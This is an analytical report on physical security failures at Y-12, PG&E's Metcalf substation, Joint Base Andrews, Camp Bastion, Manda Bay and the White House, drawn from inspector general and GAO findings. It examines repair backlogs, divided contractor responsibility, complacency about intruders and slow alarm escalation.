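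Site office staff had probably misread the policy. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance* (2013), the NNSA had said it would keep up detailed oversight of nuclear and other highly hazardous work, including work at Y-12. D'Agostino said at the September hearing that he expected his staff to oversee contractors, and that he wanted to find out how the message had changed on its way to the site offices. But the misunderstanding had much the same effect as a bad policy, and headquarters did not notice it until after the break-in.

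Headquarters was poorly placed to notice the broken equipment. An NNSA task force concluded that the agency relied "overwhelmingly" on reviewing data that contractors supplied. In June 2011 the NNSA judged that Y-12's self-assessment system fully met expectations, although it advised the contractor to make better use of its monitoring. The DOE Office of Inspector General thought Y-12 might have reduced a major cause of the breach if it had followed this advice and acted on its equipment backlog. Representative Loretta Sanchez told the House Armed Services Committee that the contractor had received a rating of "excellent" for security in an evaluation it had drafted itself.

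Outside inspections had not produced lasting repairs either. Podonsky's office inspected Y-12 in 2008 and found serious problems. The site drew up corrective actions, and D'Agostino said the NNSA had confirmed the closure of every finding, including those about cameras. Podonsky believed that conditions then deteriorated in 2010 and 2011. A closed finding shows that a camera worked when it was checked, but it is little evidence that the camera kept working over the next two years.

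### Substitutes after the break-in

Y-12 repaired its cameras within days but continued to rely on substitutes. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) examined Argus, the new alarm and access control system that the technicians had been installing. Argus had cost more than $50 million. To stay within budget, the NNSA had dropped plans to replace old sensors and wiring cabinets, so the new system had to run on aging parts.

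Argus was more sensitive than the old system, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 percent when it came into use. Y-12 took steps to reduce them after the break-in, but between May 2012 and July 2014 they made up on average more than 35 percent of the alarms operators handled each month. Operators said the constant distraction made them less efficient. At Metcalf, too, poor maintenance of perimeter equipment had apparently been a major source of alarms.

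By October 2011, before Argus went live, its future users had listed almost 200 faults and considered 36 of them critical. Many concerned the maps on the operators' screens, which showed clutter such as parking lots and used unfamiliar labels. The project manager postponed the fixes until the system was running, and security officials were asked not to raise the faults at daily project meetings. Nearly half of the significant faults remained when the auditors looked.

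Three years after a break-in exposed the overuse of compensatory measures, Y-12 was again relying on one. Site officials told the auditors that they would use additional staff to make up for the old equipment until funding arrived. A site review estimated that a full solution would cost about $300 million, but the NNSA said that the true cost was unknown. The NNSA had no detailed plan or schedule for the work, and the use of additional staff had no end date.

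Paying for more staff may have been reasonable. The extra staff were actually in place, whereas in 2012 Albaugh found no proper cover for the cameras, and $300 million is a lot to spend on wiring and sensors if a few more operators can do the job. But nobody could properly compare the two options without a cost estimate and a date for the replacement.

### When a backlog is tolerable

Defenders of a site like Y-12 can fairly object that no large site has everything working. Cameras stand outdoors in all weather, and one that Y-12 repaired after the break-in failed again within days. An inspector who arrives after a breach will always find something broken and may be tempted to blame the breach on it.

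The objection is correct as far as it goes. Suppose a site has 500 cameras and sensors, and each runs for an average of two years before it fails. The average number out of service is then:

500 × repair time ÷ (two years + repair time)

If every repair takes one day, an average of about 0.7 devices are out at any time. Assuming that devices fail independently, at least one is out about half the time, so a site that required every device to work would fail its own standard that often, even with excellent maintenance. If repairs take a week and a half, about 7 devices are out on average. If they take six months, about 100 are out, or one in five. The devices are equally reliable in all three cases, so a long list of outages mostly reflects slow repairs.

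A deadline is therefore the most obvious difference between a managed repair backlog and a dangerous one. It should cover the completed repair, not just the start of work, and someone senior should have to explain each overdue item. Y-12's goal of 5 to 10 days did cover the completed repair, but it was not binding and applied only to items rated critical, so a camera could be out for months without anyone breaking a rule.

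Repair deadlines should depend on how much a device's failure would reduce the time guards have to respond. Y-12 ranked repairs by type of device and put its cameras in a lower category, even though a camera overlooking a parking lot can wait longer than the only fixed camera on a stretch of fence next to bomb-grade uranium. In the earlier example, losing the camera turned a 2.5-minute margin into a 2-minute shortfall, which should put it at the top of the repair list. Losing one of two overlapping cameras might not reduce the guards' time at all.

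Somebody other than the contractor should also approve the substitute. Pantex required federal approval of compensatory measures, and after the break-in NNSA officials said Y-12 should have done the same. An outside official can ask how long the guard takes to reach the spot and when the repair is due, and can refuse to extend the arrangement. Approval would probably have helped at Y-12 because it would have given federal staff the authority they thought they lacked. But approval could become a formality, particularly if the official relies on the contractor's figures. The inspectors published no data showing that Pantex had shorter outages.

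The outages also need to be assessed together, because substitutes that work separately can fail in combination. Suppose a guard stationed 2 minutes away covers a broken camera, and the response team takes another 5 minutes to arrive. The total is 7 minutes, within the limit of 8. A second camera then fails 2 minutes away in the opposite direction, and the same guard covers it. Each outage is within the limit on its own. But if a deer sets off the sensor in the first zone and an intruder sets off the one in the second a minute later, the guard reaches the first zone and then needs 4 minutes to drive to the other. The guard gets there 5 minutes after the intruder's alarm, and the response team arrives 5 minutes after that, 2 minutes over the limit.

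A daily list with one line for each device can hide the problems that arise when two devices are out at once, since each line shows a substitute in place. Someone has to mark the outages and the guards on a map, check how the times add up, and tell the officers coming on duty what is out. By 2015, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General, managers had said they were tracking repair times and data on compensatory measures to find problem areas. Y-12 was already listing broken equipment every day before the break-in, so much of the information they needed was available then.

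## Cost-cutting and divided responsibility among contractors

Private companies supplied the guards at both Y-12 and Metcalf. Contractors may reduce security to increase their profits or because the client has cut the budget. Security can also deteriorate when nobody is trying to save money, if one organization runs the sensors, another employs the guards and a third pays for repairs.

These explanations call for different remedies. A client can replace a contractor who cheats and pay an underfunded one more, but neither step helps much if nobody is in charge of the whole system. The inquiries contain some evidence for all three explanations, and the most for divided responsibility.

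### Two companies at Y-12

The NNSA had separate prime contracts with two companies at Y-12, so each answered to the agency rather than to the other. B&W Y-12 ran the plant, including its alarms, cameras and security tests, while WSI-Oak Ridge supplied and trained the guards. A guard who found a broken camera therefore depended on another company to fix it. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General concluded that this structure made it harder to manage security as a whole.

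The two companies also had different priorities for Argus, the new alarm system. WSI raised many concerns about it and in some cases recommended a delay. A working group from both companies identified the problems it considered significant for security. B&W's project manager postponed many of the fixes as "enhancements" and could not tell the inspectors how many had been made before the break-in.

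Poor coordination may also explain why guards mistook the hammering on the uranium store for maintenance work. Officers told the inspectors that crews often turned up at night without warning. The plant shift superintendent's office confirmed that crews worked early in the morning, but said both companies took part in approving the work. The inspectors could not reconcile these accounts. Both could be true if the approvals reached WSI's managers but not its officers.

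In 2006 the inspector general reported that 90 new concrete barriers at Y-12 had gun ports too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard company could have sent the plant's operator the right dimensions before construction, but did not.

### Where the cuts came from

The NNSA's budget for physical security doubled from about $360 million in 2001 to $728 million in 2008. GAO describes reforms from 2009 onward that were partly meant to reduce spending. Guards made up about 60 percent of the budget, so they were an obvious place to save. In 2011 and 2012, NNSA review teams visited six sites and identified about $53 million in possible savings. Officials and contractors at several sites told GAO that some of the proposed cuts may have encouraged inappropriate risks.

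In December 2011 the NNSA told Y-12 to plan for less security money. Headquarters officials said the site's footprint was changing and its technology was improving. WSI responded by ending nightly interior patrols and running fewer roving patrols. It also announced plans to shed 70 people from a guard force of more than 500. Department of Energy inspectors later put the planned reduction at 55 and attributed the plan to B&W, according to ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014). The job cuts cannot have caused the break-in, because they had not taken effect when it happened and the site later canceled them. But according to GAO, some smaller reductions had already happened.

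That same December, the NNSA's security chief told Y-12 to stop working toward full compliance with the department's 2008 threat policy, which describes the attackers a nuclear site must be able to defeat. The chief expected a less demanding policy to replace it and thought full compliance would complicate plans for a much smaller guard force. Y-12 was therefore planning its guard force around a policy that the department had still not issued in March 2014.

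The canceled patrols might have found the activists sooner. Megan Rice estimated that they had about half an hour between reaching the sensor fences and meeting a guard. The real patrol schedule is not public, but a hypothetical patrol that passed the building once every two hours, at unpredictable times, would have had a 1 in 4 chance of coming by during that half hour and a 1 in 8 chance of coming by in the first 15 minutes, before the activists reached the wall.

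The NNSA also dropped an extra delay barrier while the uranium store was under construction. One official told the inspector general that the building's own security features made the barrier unnecessary, while others said the reason was money. The inspectors thought the barrier would have complicated or delayed the intrusion and perhaps prevented it. Either way, the NNSA made the decision, and neither contractor can be blamed for it.

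Y-12 was under budget pressure, and much of it came from the client. According to ExchangeMonitor, headquarters recommended cutting the number of alarm technicians when Y-12 had asked for more. But other NNSA sites faced the same pressure, and a departmental review after the break-in found that the risks behind it were concentrated at Y-12. Budget cuts do more damage where nobody is in a position to refuse them. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, the contractor declined 5 of the 24 recommendations from the NNSA's review team, partly because they would probably have increased the site's risks.

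### What the contracts rewarded

The evidence that contractors cut corners for profit is weaker. The inspector general attributed the lost patrols to the NNSA's instruction and did not report that WSI kept the savings. But the department's inspectors criticized the contracts' performance incentives, which they said "emphasized early, under-budget completion of projects or rewarded insufficient performance."

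The DOE Office of Inspector General found that the Argus project had met its schedule, budget and all baseline requirements. Y-12 then paid consultants nearly $1.3 million to review the system, and they concluded that it needed extensive reengineering. Some users said the deadline had taken priority over performance. Managers replied that any project involves such trade-offs, but the auditors thought this one had given up too much.

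Two older findings come closer to corner-cutting. The plant's operator once collected $525,000 for completing three security upgrades, although it finished two of them after the deadline in its incentive agreement. In 2005, the inspector general found that guards at Oak Ridge spent about 40 percent less time on combat refresher training than their training plan specified. The company reported the planned hours as actual hours, and guards signed attendance sheets for training they had not received. Less training could have saved the company money, but the inspector general's summary gives no figure.

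The NNSA relied on contractor self-assessments for its ratings, so it was unlikely to notice problems like these. GAO found that B&W's self-monitoring system, which the NNSA had certified, did not track some key measures of nuisance alarms and equipment maintenance until after the break-in. B&W could therefore earn good ratings without falsifying anything.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, like Y-12, overrated its own security. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), Representative Cliff Stearns said that the laboratory and the NNSA's on-site managers had both given its physical security a passing rating. When the Department of Energy's independent inspectors tested it, they gave the guards' performance the lowest possible rating.

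### The leaked test

Even independent testing can fail if the contractor sees the test first, as happened in the Department of Energy's inspection after the Y-12 break-in. At about 11 p.m. on August 29, 2012, an inspector found a copy of the next day's knowledge test in the patrol vehicle of the WSI official escorting him. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how the test got there.

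The inspectors had sent the test by encrypted email to "trusted agents" at B&W and the NNSA's site office, who were to check that the questions suited Y-12. The NNSA official did not think it was his role to comment. B&W forwarded the test to a WSI manager who was not a trusted agent, and he passed it to two officers. One of them described it at a daily meeting as a set of revised "job knowledge questions" and emailed it to the shift captains to help them prepare their guards. Copies, including the answers, soon reached lieutenants and ordinary guards. The department suspended testing and rewrote the test.

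WSI's staff all denied any intent to cheat. Friedman, the inspector general, had no direct evidence to the contrary but found their testimony questionable. He did not believe supervisors who said they had not noticed the document's heading, which according to Oak Ridge Today read "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key."

The officer who first distributed the questions had warned the captains by email that it would not be a good idea for a guard "to have these in hand during an audit." WSI later gave B&W two versions of the email, one without that warning. The officer said he had considered altering the email, decided against it and then printed the edited version by mistake. Friedman could not establish whether the omission was an error or a cover-up. WSI fired the officer because it thought he had been less than truthful.

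The NNSA blamed the leak on a contractor official who had abused the role of trusted agent. Friedman thought the more basic problem was that federal officials at many sites knew too little about guard work to review such a test, so the inspectors had to show it to the contractor. The two explanations are compatible. A B&W official said he had shared inspection materials with guard managers in much the same way at another site. The NNSA's hands-off policy is unlikely to be the whole cause, since the inspector general had reported in 2004 on allegations of improper conduct in Oak Ridge guard tests going back to the mid-1980s.

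### One company, several budgets

PG&E owned the Metcalf site and hired its guards, but divided responsibility for security within the company. The corporate security department managed the control center, while the electric operations business paid for the guards at substations. Each business unit also paid to maintain its own security equipment, and PG&E found that the units' competing priorities had caused long delays in repairs. One unit removed some of the lights installed after the 2013 attack because neighbors had complained, although the burglars who later broke in entered at a different spot.

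On February 14, 2014, ten months after that attack, PG&E eliminated the post of the roving supervisor who checked on the guards, leaving only random spot checks by corporate security. The review tentatively attributes the decision to a conflict between the need for supervision and "unbudgeted expenses." PG&E acknowledged that the supervisor's absence may have contributed to the missed patrols six months later, and it restored the post immediately after the burglary.

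The guard contract required new officers to demonstrate that they understood their procedures and to complete a checklist after training. The control center's contract required operators to have 24 hours of training on the system before working alone, but PG&E had no documented process for verifying that training. A single PG&E employee supervised the contract staff there and served as their liaison, but spent most of the time processing requests for site access. The contractor may have saved money by cutting back on training, but PG&E kept no records that would show whether it did.

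PG&E concluded that many of the contributing causes might stem from leaving the business units to manage and fund security. Several contributors to the review worked in corporate security, which stood to gain a larger budget from that conclusion. But PG&E also blamed corporate security's managers for neglecting supervision and training, which makes the review more credible.

The $50,000 fine gave PG&E little financial reason to spend more. The California Public Utilities Commission found no sign that the violation was willful. PG&E's authorized revenue for 2014 was about $7.1 billion, or roughly $50,000 every four minutes. At a hypothetical $40 an hour, a supervisor working one eight-hour shift a night from February 14 until the burglary would have cost about $62,000. Counting only the fine, PG&E would have saved money by eliminating the post even if it had known the burglary was coming.

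### Breaches without contractors

Intruders got into both Joint Base Andrews and the White House, although government staff guarded them. At Andrews, a guard's lapse at the gate let the intruder in. The White House officers worked for the Secret Service, which was short of staff and of money for radios. No guard company could have profited from either failure. Two cases can't show whether contractors make breaches more common, but they show that replacing contractors with public employees is not enough to prevent breaches.

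Divided responsibility best fits the evidence from Y-12 and Metcalf because it explains why known problems lasted so long. At Y-12, the guards dealt with the false alarms and broken cameras, B&W controlled the repairs, and federal officials thought they could not intervene. At Metcalf, corporate security knew about the poor maintenance, but the business units controlled the funding. Budget cuts worsened the problems at both sites, partly because the people making them did not have to answer for the effect on the whole system. The main weakness of this explanation is that every large organization divides its work, so investigators who look for divided responsibility after a breach will probably find some.

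### Contract terms and checks

The most direct remedy is to give one organization the equipment, the guards and the money for both. Within weeks of the break-in, the NNSA placed WSI under B&W, and B&W later took over the guards itself. For its next contract to run Y-12 and Pantex, the NNSA required the operator to provide the guards and prohibited subcontracting, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 09*. An earlier draft had included the guards, but the NNSA had removed them under pressure from WSI.

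PG&E similarly planned to make its corporate security department responsible for maintaining and replacing security equipment at remote sites by the end of 2015, with an annual budget for the work. Its new guard company appears to have been able to track officers' movements, though the redactions make this uncertain. Such tracking would let PG&E find out during a shift if nobody was patrolling the fence.

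Combining the contracts has the drawback of removing a company that might complain. WSI had objected to the faults in Argus partly because its own officers had to use the system. A single chain of command also does not ensure that a contractor is honest, since WSI was already B&W's subcontractor when the inspector found the leaked test.

A single contractor therefore needs to be tested by people who do not work for it. After the leak, the department's inspectors began using emails that recipients could not forward, and in at least one case they checked test materials in person. Friedman also wanted knowledgeable federal officials to replace contractors as reviewers wherever possible.

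The contractor's fee should depend on those tests and on figures the client can check for itself, such as the number of days a camera stays broken. The client could withhold payment for a new alarm system until the officers who will use it have accepted it. That would have given B&W's project manager a reason to fix the faults in Argus before switching it on.

Similarly, anyone who wants to end a patrol or remove a barrier should have to estimate how much less time the guards would have to respond, and the person responsible for the whole site should have to approve the cut. The NNSA justified its cuts at Y-12 partly by pointing to new technology. Such an estimate might have shown that the technology was not yet working well enough to replace anyone.

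Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Donald Alston, a retired Air Force general, favored going further and making the guards federal employees in their reviews for the energy secretary, according to POGO's *Experts*. Alston acknowledged that this would sacrifice some "local unity of command" in exchange for better oversight from headquarters. At Y-12, federalizing the guards would again have put them and the equipment under different managers.

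Federal guards would also have depended on a disorganized headquarters. The NNSA divided its security program between two headquarters offices in July 2013 and merged them again in February 2014. GAO found that it made both changes without first producing the overall security plan its own task force had asked for after the break-in.

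## Assuming that an intruder is harmless

In February 2021, an intruder spent five hours on Joint Base Andrews, which was guarded by government staff, and boarded a parked jet. Several people saw him but did not stop him, mostly because he looked as if he belonged.

Three assumptions can lead people to leave an intruder alone. They may take a stranger for someone with permission to be there. They may realize that somebody has broken in but assume it is only a thief or a protester. Or their commanders may have concluded years earlier that nobody would seriously attack the site, so no guard is close enough to notice. Asking the stranger a single question can correct the first mistake, but the third is much harder to correct because it determines where the fences and guards are.

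### Five hours at Joint Base Andrews

The man, who was 36, homeless and wanted on an outstanding warrant, drove up to the base's Virginia Gate at 7:16 a.m. on February 4. The airman on duty was fully trained but distracted by a personal problem, and let him in without proper credentials. Task & Purpose's *America's most important base was breached* reports that the airman used neither the biometric ID system nor the list of approved visitors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Inspector General* reports that the airman could not remember whether the man had shown any identification, even after watching a video of the encounter.

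Seyler's *Three security failures allowed intruder on base, aboard military aircraft* gives the fullest timeline. The man spent about an hour at the base's shops and food court, and investigators could not trace him for the next two hours. At 11:45 he was in the passenger terminal of the 89th Airlift Wing, the unit that flies the president, looking through the glass doors toward the aircraft. A staff member asked him, "Can I help you?" (Pawlyk, 2021, *Distracted Guard, Gate Malfunction Allowed Intruder to Board Aircraft*). He said something about needing a ride, and the staff member showed him out and watched him cross the street. Because the question was an offer of help, he could answer it without saying who he was.

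Twenty-three minutes later he walked onto the flight line, where the aircraft park, through an automatic gate that had stuck about 18 inches open. Staff had reported six malfunctions of that gate in the previous year. A few weeks earlier it had failed to close fully, and the repair apparently did not last. The Air Force Inspector General found that no indicator showed whether the gate was shut, no rule set how often to check it, and no office was responsible for checking. Five people drove or walked through the neighboring entry section in the two days around the breach without noticing the gap.

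The man then walked 500 to 700 feet to a C-40, a passenger jet for cabinet members and senior commanders, which was open for a training session. The security patrol had parked where it could not see the aircraft. Two crew members on board watched him walk past them to the back of the plane and leave a few minutes later. They didn't speak to him or report him.

The intruder drew attention because of his hat, which was bright red or pink, with balls on top that looked a little like mouse ears. CBS News' *An intruder at Air Force One's home base wandered around for hours* credits an airman in the operations office with noticing him. Seyler describes two airmen at the terminal who had both come across the man, compared notes and decided that he didn't belong. They called the base defense operations center, and guards detained him within two minutes. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's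 inspector general, admitted that until then "we had no idea we had an unauthorized civilian on the base."

### Relying on the gate

The response was fast once someone raised the alarm. The man needed about two to two and a half minutes to walk from the gap in the gate to the jet at a normal pace. Guards who could reach him in two minutes might have met him at the aircraft's stairs, but only if someone had called as soon as he came through the gap.

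The crew did not need to judge the intruder's intent, because a local instruction said that people on the flight line should challenge anyone without a visible restricted area badge and detain that person until guards came. The crew was concentrating on training and did not notice that he had no badge. His dark clothes resembled those of civilian maintenance workers, and even military aircrew often fly in civilian clothes, according to a passage from the official report quoted in Task & Purpose.

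The official report partly excused the crew, saying that they had "a reasonable expectation of security while parked inside a restricted area." Relying on that expectation is understandable, but it removes most of the benefit of having several layers of security. Suppose a base has three layers that each stop 90 percent of intruders. If the layers work independently, 1 intruder in 1,000 gets past all three, but that rises to 1 in 10 if the people at the inner two stop checking because they trust the first.

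Said attributed the lapse at the gate to human error and found no systemic problem at the base. The training may well have been adequate. But the terminal employee and the aircrew also let the man go without asking for a badge, and the gate guard's error doesn't explain why they did. The published report is heavily redacted, and the redacted parts may contain reasons for Said's conclusion.

### Hammering at Y-12 and holes at Camp Bastion

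The guards at Y-12 mistook the hammering on the uranium store for maintenance work. They said that crews often came at night unannounced. The NNSA questioned this after reading a draft of the inquiry report, and the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General did not determine how common such visits were. Plant officials did confirm that roofers, utility repairers and fire personnel worked early in the morning, under an approval process.

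The dispute over how common night work was matters less than it seems to, because the officers had reason to check the hammering either way. The noise should have worried them if night work was rare, and if unannounced crews were common, they could not tell a crew from an intruder by the sound. Fence alarms had also just gone off. Since the work needed approval, a call to the superintendent's office would probably have established within a minute or two whether a crew was there.

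The first guard to reach the three activists could see that they were not a maintenance crew. He briefly stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call, then let them walk around and take things out of their backpacks. The inspectors do not say that he had judged them harmless, and poor training or confusion could also explain what he did. The activists were peaceful, but he had no way of knowing what was in the bags. Protesters can also harm a site, as the paint in the aircraft engines at RAF Brize Norton showed.

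A similar assumption came before a lethal attack on Camp Bastion, a British base in Afghanistan that shared a perimeter with the American Camp Leatherneck. U.S. Central Command's *Executive Summary* of its investigation describes a breach of the perimeter fence in the American sector in late June 2012 and three more in the British sector in July and August. Nobody saw who made the three holes in the British sector, and patrols found them later. The British guard force attributed them to "scrappers," local people who stole metal to sell. Many officers, including the American regional commander, Major General Mark Gurganus, were concerned about the holes but accepted this explanation.

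On the night of September 14, 2012, 15 Taliban fighters in American uniforms cut through the fence at Camp Bastion and reached the airfield. They killed two Americans, wounded 17 other people and destroyed six Harrier jets. Guards occupied only 11 of the camp's 24 towers that night, and the tower nearest the hole was empty. The surviving attacker said that guards in another tower pointed a light at the group once it was inside but did nothing more, according to U.S. Central Command's full report, *Army Regulation (AR) 15-6 Investigation of the 14-15 September 2012 Attack* (2013). A guard from that tower told an earlier inquiry that he had not seen the attackers come through the fence. If the attacker was right, the guards may have seen American uniforms and assumed that the men were authorized, though the investigators do not suggest this.

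The investigators never learned who made the earlier holes, so scrap thieves may have made them. Even so, people had breached the fence of a base in a war zone at least three times without a guard noticing.

### Why commanders expected no attack

The commanders at Bastion expected a vehicle bomb at a gate, an insider attack, or rockets and mortars from outside. Most of the leaders interviewed had not expected an assault on foot, because the base was isolated, nobody had directly attacked it before, and intelligence agencies had given no specific warning. But according to the base's own anti-terrorism plan, a determined force might breach the perimeter.

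They also had more recent warnings about the airfield. In March 2012 an interpreter drove a stolen vehicle onto it and narrowly missed Gurganus. The improvements that followed mainly guarded against vehicles. In June a visiting assessment team reported uncontrolled access to the airfield. In July the Harrier squadron requested barriers for its area but did not get them because materials and engineers were in short supply.

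U.S. Central Command blamed Gurganus and Major General Gregg Sturdevant, who commanded the Marine aircraft, for a "faulty threat assessment" based mainly on recent enemy activity. The Independent reported that British members of Parliament also accused military chiefs of complacency. In the generals' defense, the number of Marines in the region had fallen from about 17,000 to 7,000 in six months, and higher headquarters had rejected Gurganus's request for more security troops. The investigators answered that the base had enough people all along, because it fixed nearly all the serious weaknesses soon after the attack, including staffing every tower. Those fixes show that the commanders could have staffed the towers, but not what other work they would have had to give up, or whether that would have seemed worthwhile before anyone had died.

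The case against the commanders is stronger at Manda Bay, a small American base on the Kenyan coast. On January 5, 2020, 30 to 40 fighters from al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, attacked its airfield, killed a soldier and two contract pilots, and destroyed six American aircraft. The airfield had no perimeter fence, although the living quarters about a mile away had barriers, lights and staffed towers. U.S. Africa Command's *Consolidated Summary of Approved Findings, Recommendations and Action* (2020) concluded that leaders had been "lulled by the benign threat history" and described a culture of complacency at every level. The commander of the squadron responsible for base security was unclear about why the unit was not protecting the aircraft. Some security specialists at headquarters wrongly believed that protecting them was Kenya's job.

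Two soldiers checking the runway before dawn saw what looked like hyenas through a thermal scope. They drove to within 10 to 20 meters before one of them made out three kneeling men with weapons. The attackers then fired on the vehicle and killed the driver. The soldiers were right to investigate, but the airfield had no fence and was surrounded by thick vegetation, so they didn't identify the men until they were already in range.

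Nobody had attacked Manda Bay in its sixteen years, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a base has a 10 percent chance of attack each year, independent of other years, the chance of sixteen quiet years is:

0.9^16 = 0.185

A base with a 10 percent chance of being attacked each year would get through sixteen years without an attack nearly one time in five. Manda Bay had become a full-time airfield, with up to 11 aircraft, only in 2016. At the same risk, four years without an attack would happen about two times in three, so the record since then was very little evidence that the base was safe.

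The U.S. Army's *Independent Review of the U.S. Africa Command Army Regulation 15-6 Investigation* (2021) also lists complacency as a contributing factor, but gives more weight to inadequate analysis of intelligence. It cites several reports from before the attack that together pointed to a growing threat, and says that relevant information did not reach the people responsible for the base's security. This is a fair correction, since leaders can't respond to warnings they never receive. But since 2017, Kenya had been at an official alert level that meant terrorist action was likely, and the base had not completed its required annual risk assessments. The lack of a fence around the aircraft was also obvious without secret intelligence. After more than two years without an attack, staff may have stopped taking the alert level seriously, much as they would a nuisance alarm.

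The two investigations also differ on whether a fence would have helped. The base had proposed one in November 2017, but construction was not due to start until after June 2020. The first investigation concluded that the attack would have succeeded even if every planned improvement had been finished. According to the later review, starting earlier on a temporary wire fence might have helped deter the attackers. Africa Command's summary states in one place that the base had bought the wire by the time of the attack and in another that it had not.

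### When a challenge is worth the trouble

Strangers are nearly always harmless, which is the best argument for assuming that they are. A person without a visible badge is usually a colleague who forgot it or a contractor who tucked it into a jacket. Even real intruders are often confused or curious. A month after the breach at Andrews, a man repeatedly rammed a pickup truck into the swing arm at the main gate, and the base decided that he was no threat to its operations either. Challenging people takes time and annoys them, and hardly anyone wants to demand identification from someone who may be a general.

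But being right nearly every time is not enough if the rare mistake is very expensive. If a challenge would reliably prevent the harm, it is worth making when:

probability of harm > cost of the challenge ÷ loss if the intruder does harm

Suppose a challenge takes ten minutes of two people's time, worth $20 in all, and a hostile intruder would do $10 million of damage. Challenging an intruder is then worthwhile if the chance that they are hostile is above 20 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 500,000.

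The weak point is the assumption that a challenge always works. A challenge probably works well on someone who needs to avoid attention, such as a thief or a saboteur. It would work much less well on fifteen men with rifles, although the challenger might at least raise the alarm. If a challenge prevents the loss only one time in ten, the threshold rises to 1 in 50,000.

That difference could change the decision. For example, staff on a flight line might come across 1,000 people a year without visible badges, of whom an average of one per century, or 1 in 100,000, intends harm. Challenging all of them would cost $20,000 a year. If an attack would do $10 million in damage and every challenge works, the challenges would save an average of $100,000 a year. If only one in ten works, they would save $10,000, which is less than they cost. The damage would then have to exceed $20 million to justify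 challenging everyone, which is plausible for a row of government jets.

Nobody can tell by looking at a stranger whether the chance of harm is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5 million. A site should therefore work out the threshold in advance and give staff a simple rule, such as challenging everyone without a badge. Andrews already had that rule, so a base also needs to check whether people follow it. For example, it could occasionally send an employee without a badge across the flight line and count how many people challenge them.

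The low threshold justifies questioning an intruder but not using force. If shooting a harmless person is as bad as the loss it is meant to prevent, a guard would need to believe harm is more likely than not before shooting, and the law may require more. At Y-12, telling the three intruders to put down their backpacks would have been much closer to questioning them than to using force.

The same comparison applies to fences and guards. The attack at Manda Bay caused about $71.6 million in damage, according to the Army's review, down from an earlier estimate of $94 million. On that figure, spending $500,000 a year on protecting the airfield would have been worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.7 percentage points, even without counting the three deaths.

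### The route a harmless intruder leaves behind

An intruder's intentions are no guide to those of the next person who uses the same route. The Air Force said it had "zero reason" to think that the man at Andrews meant to hurt anyone, but it learned this by questioning him after he had been inside the plane. Said was also certain that the man could never have reached the president's aircraft, which were about a mile away behind much stronger security. That is probably true, and a base has good reason to guard some aircraft less heavily than others. But a saboteur could have walked through the same gap and boarded the same C-40.

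A site should therefore investigate a harmless breach as if the intruder had been dangerous. At Bastion, that would have meant asking why no guard had seen anyone at the fence, whether or not the culprits wanted scrap metal. At Andrews, the most urgent question was how the man had reached the flight line. He at first told the guards he couldn't remember exactly how he had got onto the base. The operations center did not learn that the gate was stuck open until 2:57 p.m., nearly three hours after he had walked through it.

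## Slow escalation after an alarm

At Andrews, guards detained the intruder within two minutes of being called. In other breaches, people raised the alarm early, and the delay came afterwards, during the response.

Escalation can stall at four points. The person who notices something may fail to warn anyone else. The warning may get through, but nobody sends a guard. A guard may go but do too little. The people who could lock doors or search for a second intruder may not hear of the breach until much later. Each stall leaves less time to stop the intruder before they get through the remaining barriers.

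The White House intrusion of September 19, 2014, is the best example of slow escalation, because security cameras recorded most of it and investigators could time it almost to the second.

### Thirty seconds on the North Lawn

The fullest account is *2014 White House Fence Jumping Incident* (2016), by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Secret Service. At about 7:19 p.m., two officers on foot patrol saw Omar Gonzalez, a 42-year-old army veteran, starting to climb the north fence. They ran at him, shouting. One tried to radio "fence jumper," and the other reached for him and missed. Gonzalez got over the 7-foot-6-inch fence, ran for the front door and was inside in less than 30 seconds. According to Representative Jason Chaffetz, who chaired the hearing published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *U.S. Secret Service* (2015),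 Gonzalez had a limp and a partly amputated foot, and was wearing Crocs.

Two members of the Emergency Response Team, the tactical unit on the grounds, were stationed east of the door. The alarm panel there made no sound, so they came out only when they heard yelling from the fence. Gonzalez swerved away from them into some bushes. A dog handler on the other side of the entrance was on a personal phone call and didn't notice Gonzalez until he was already running across the lawn. The handler set off about eight seconds after the other two and reached the bushes just behind Gonzalez. He did not release the dog because he thought it had not had time to identify its target.

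The officer outside the front door had heard nothing on the radio. He saw colleagues running with guns drawn, thought there was a fight near the bushes and took cover behind a pillar. He shouted at Gonzalez to get down, but Gonzalez went past him. The officer just inside had heard nothing either. She saw an officer outside with a gun out, realized something was wrong and was trying to lock the doors when Gonzalez pushed through and knocked her backward.

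She followed him and twice tried to subdue him, once mistaking her flashlight for her baton, and then drew her gun. Response team members reached the doors about 2 seconds after Gonzalez but spent roughly another 20 planning their entry. They did not know the layout of the building, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shocking report details Secret Service blunders with White House fence jumper*. An officer from another post finally tackled Gonzalez near the East Room, and two agents who had just finished their shift helped handcuff him. They found a pocket knife on him. The episode took about three minutes. President Obama and his daughters had left by helicopter minutes before it began.

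### Warnings that did not arrive

By the time Gonzalez reached the door, several people had tried to warn the officers there. Officers at a post near the fence had pressed a button meant to alert fixed posts across the complex. But when the Secret Service installed new alert equipment in September 2013, it left out the audible alarm to "minimize panic and disruption" in the White House.

The DHS Office of Inspector General found that the Secret Service's own uniformed and presidential protection divisions had asked for the equipment in the mansion to be silent, though many employees assumed the request came from outside the agency. An email told sergeants that the equipment would be silent and that they should not report this as a fault. Many officers did not know, and some called the decision "shocking" or "negligent" when they found out.

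An officer in the control room saw the fence alarm on a panel and yelled "jumper." The emergency alert also sounded there, but it was about as loud as a phone, and the staff could not hear it because the room gets noisy during an incident. They received an "excited and muffled" radio message and were trying to replay it when a clearer one came in. The dispatcher then rebroadcast the warning, but the transmission did not go through. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the officer raising the alarm did not know it had failed.

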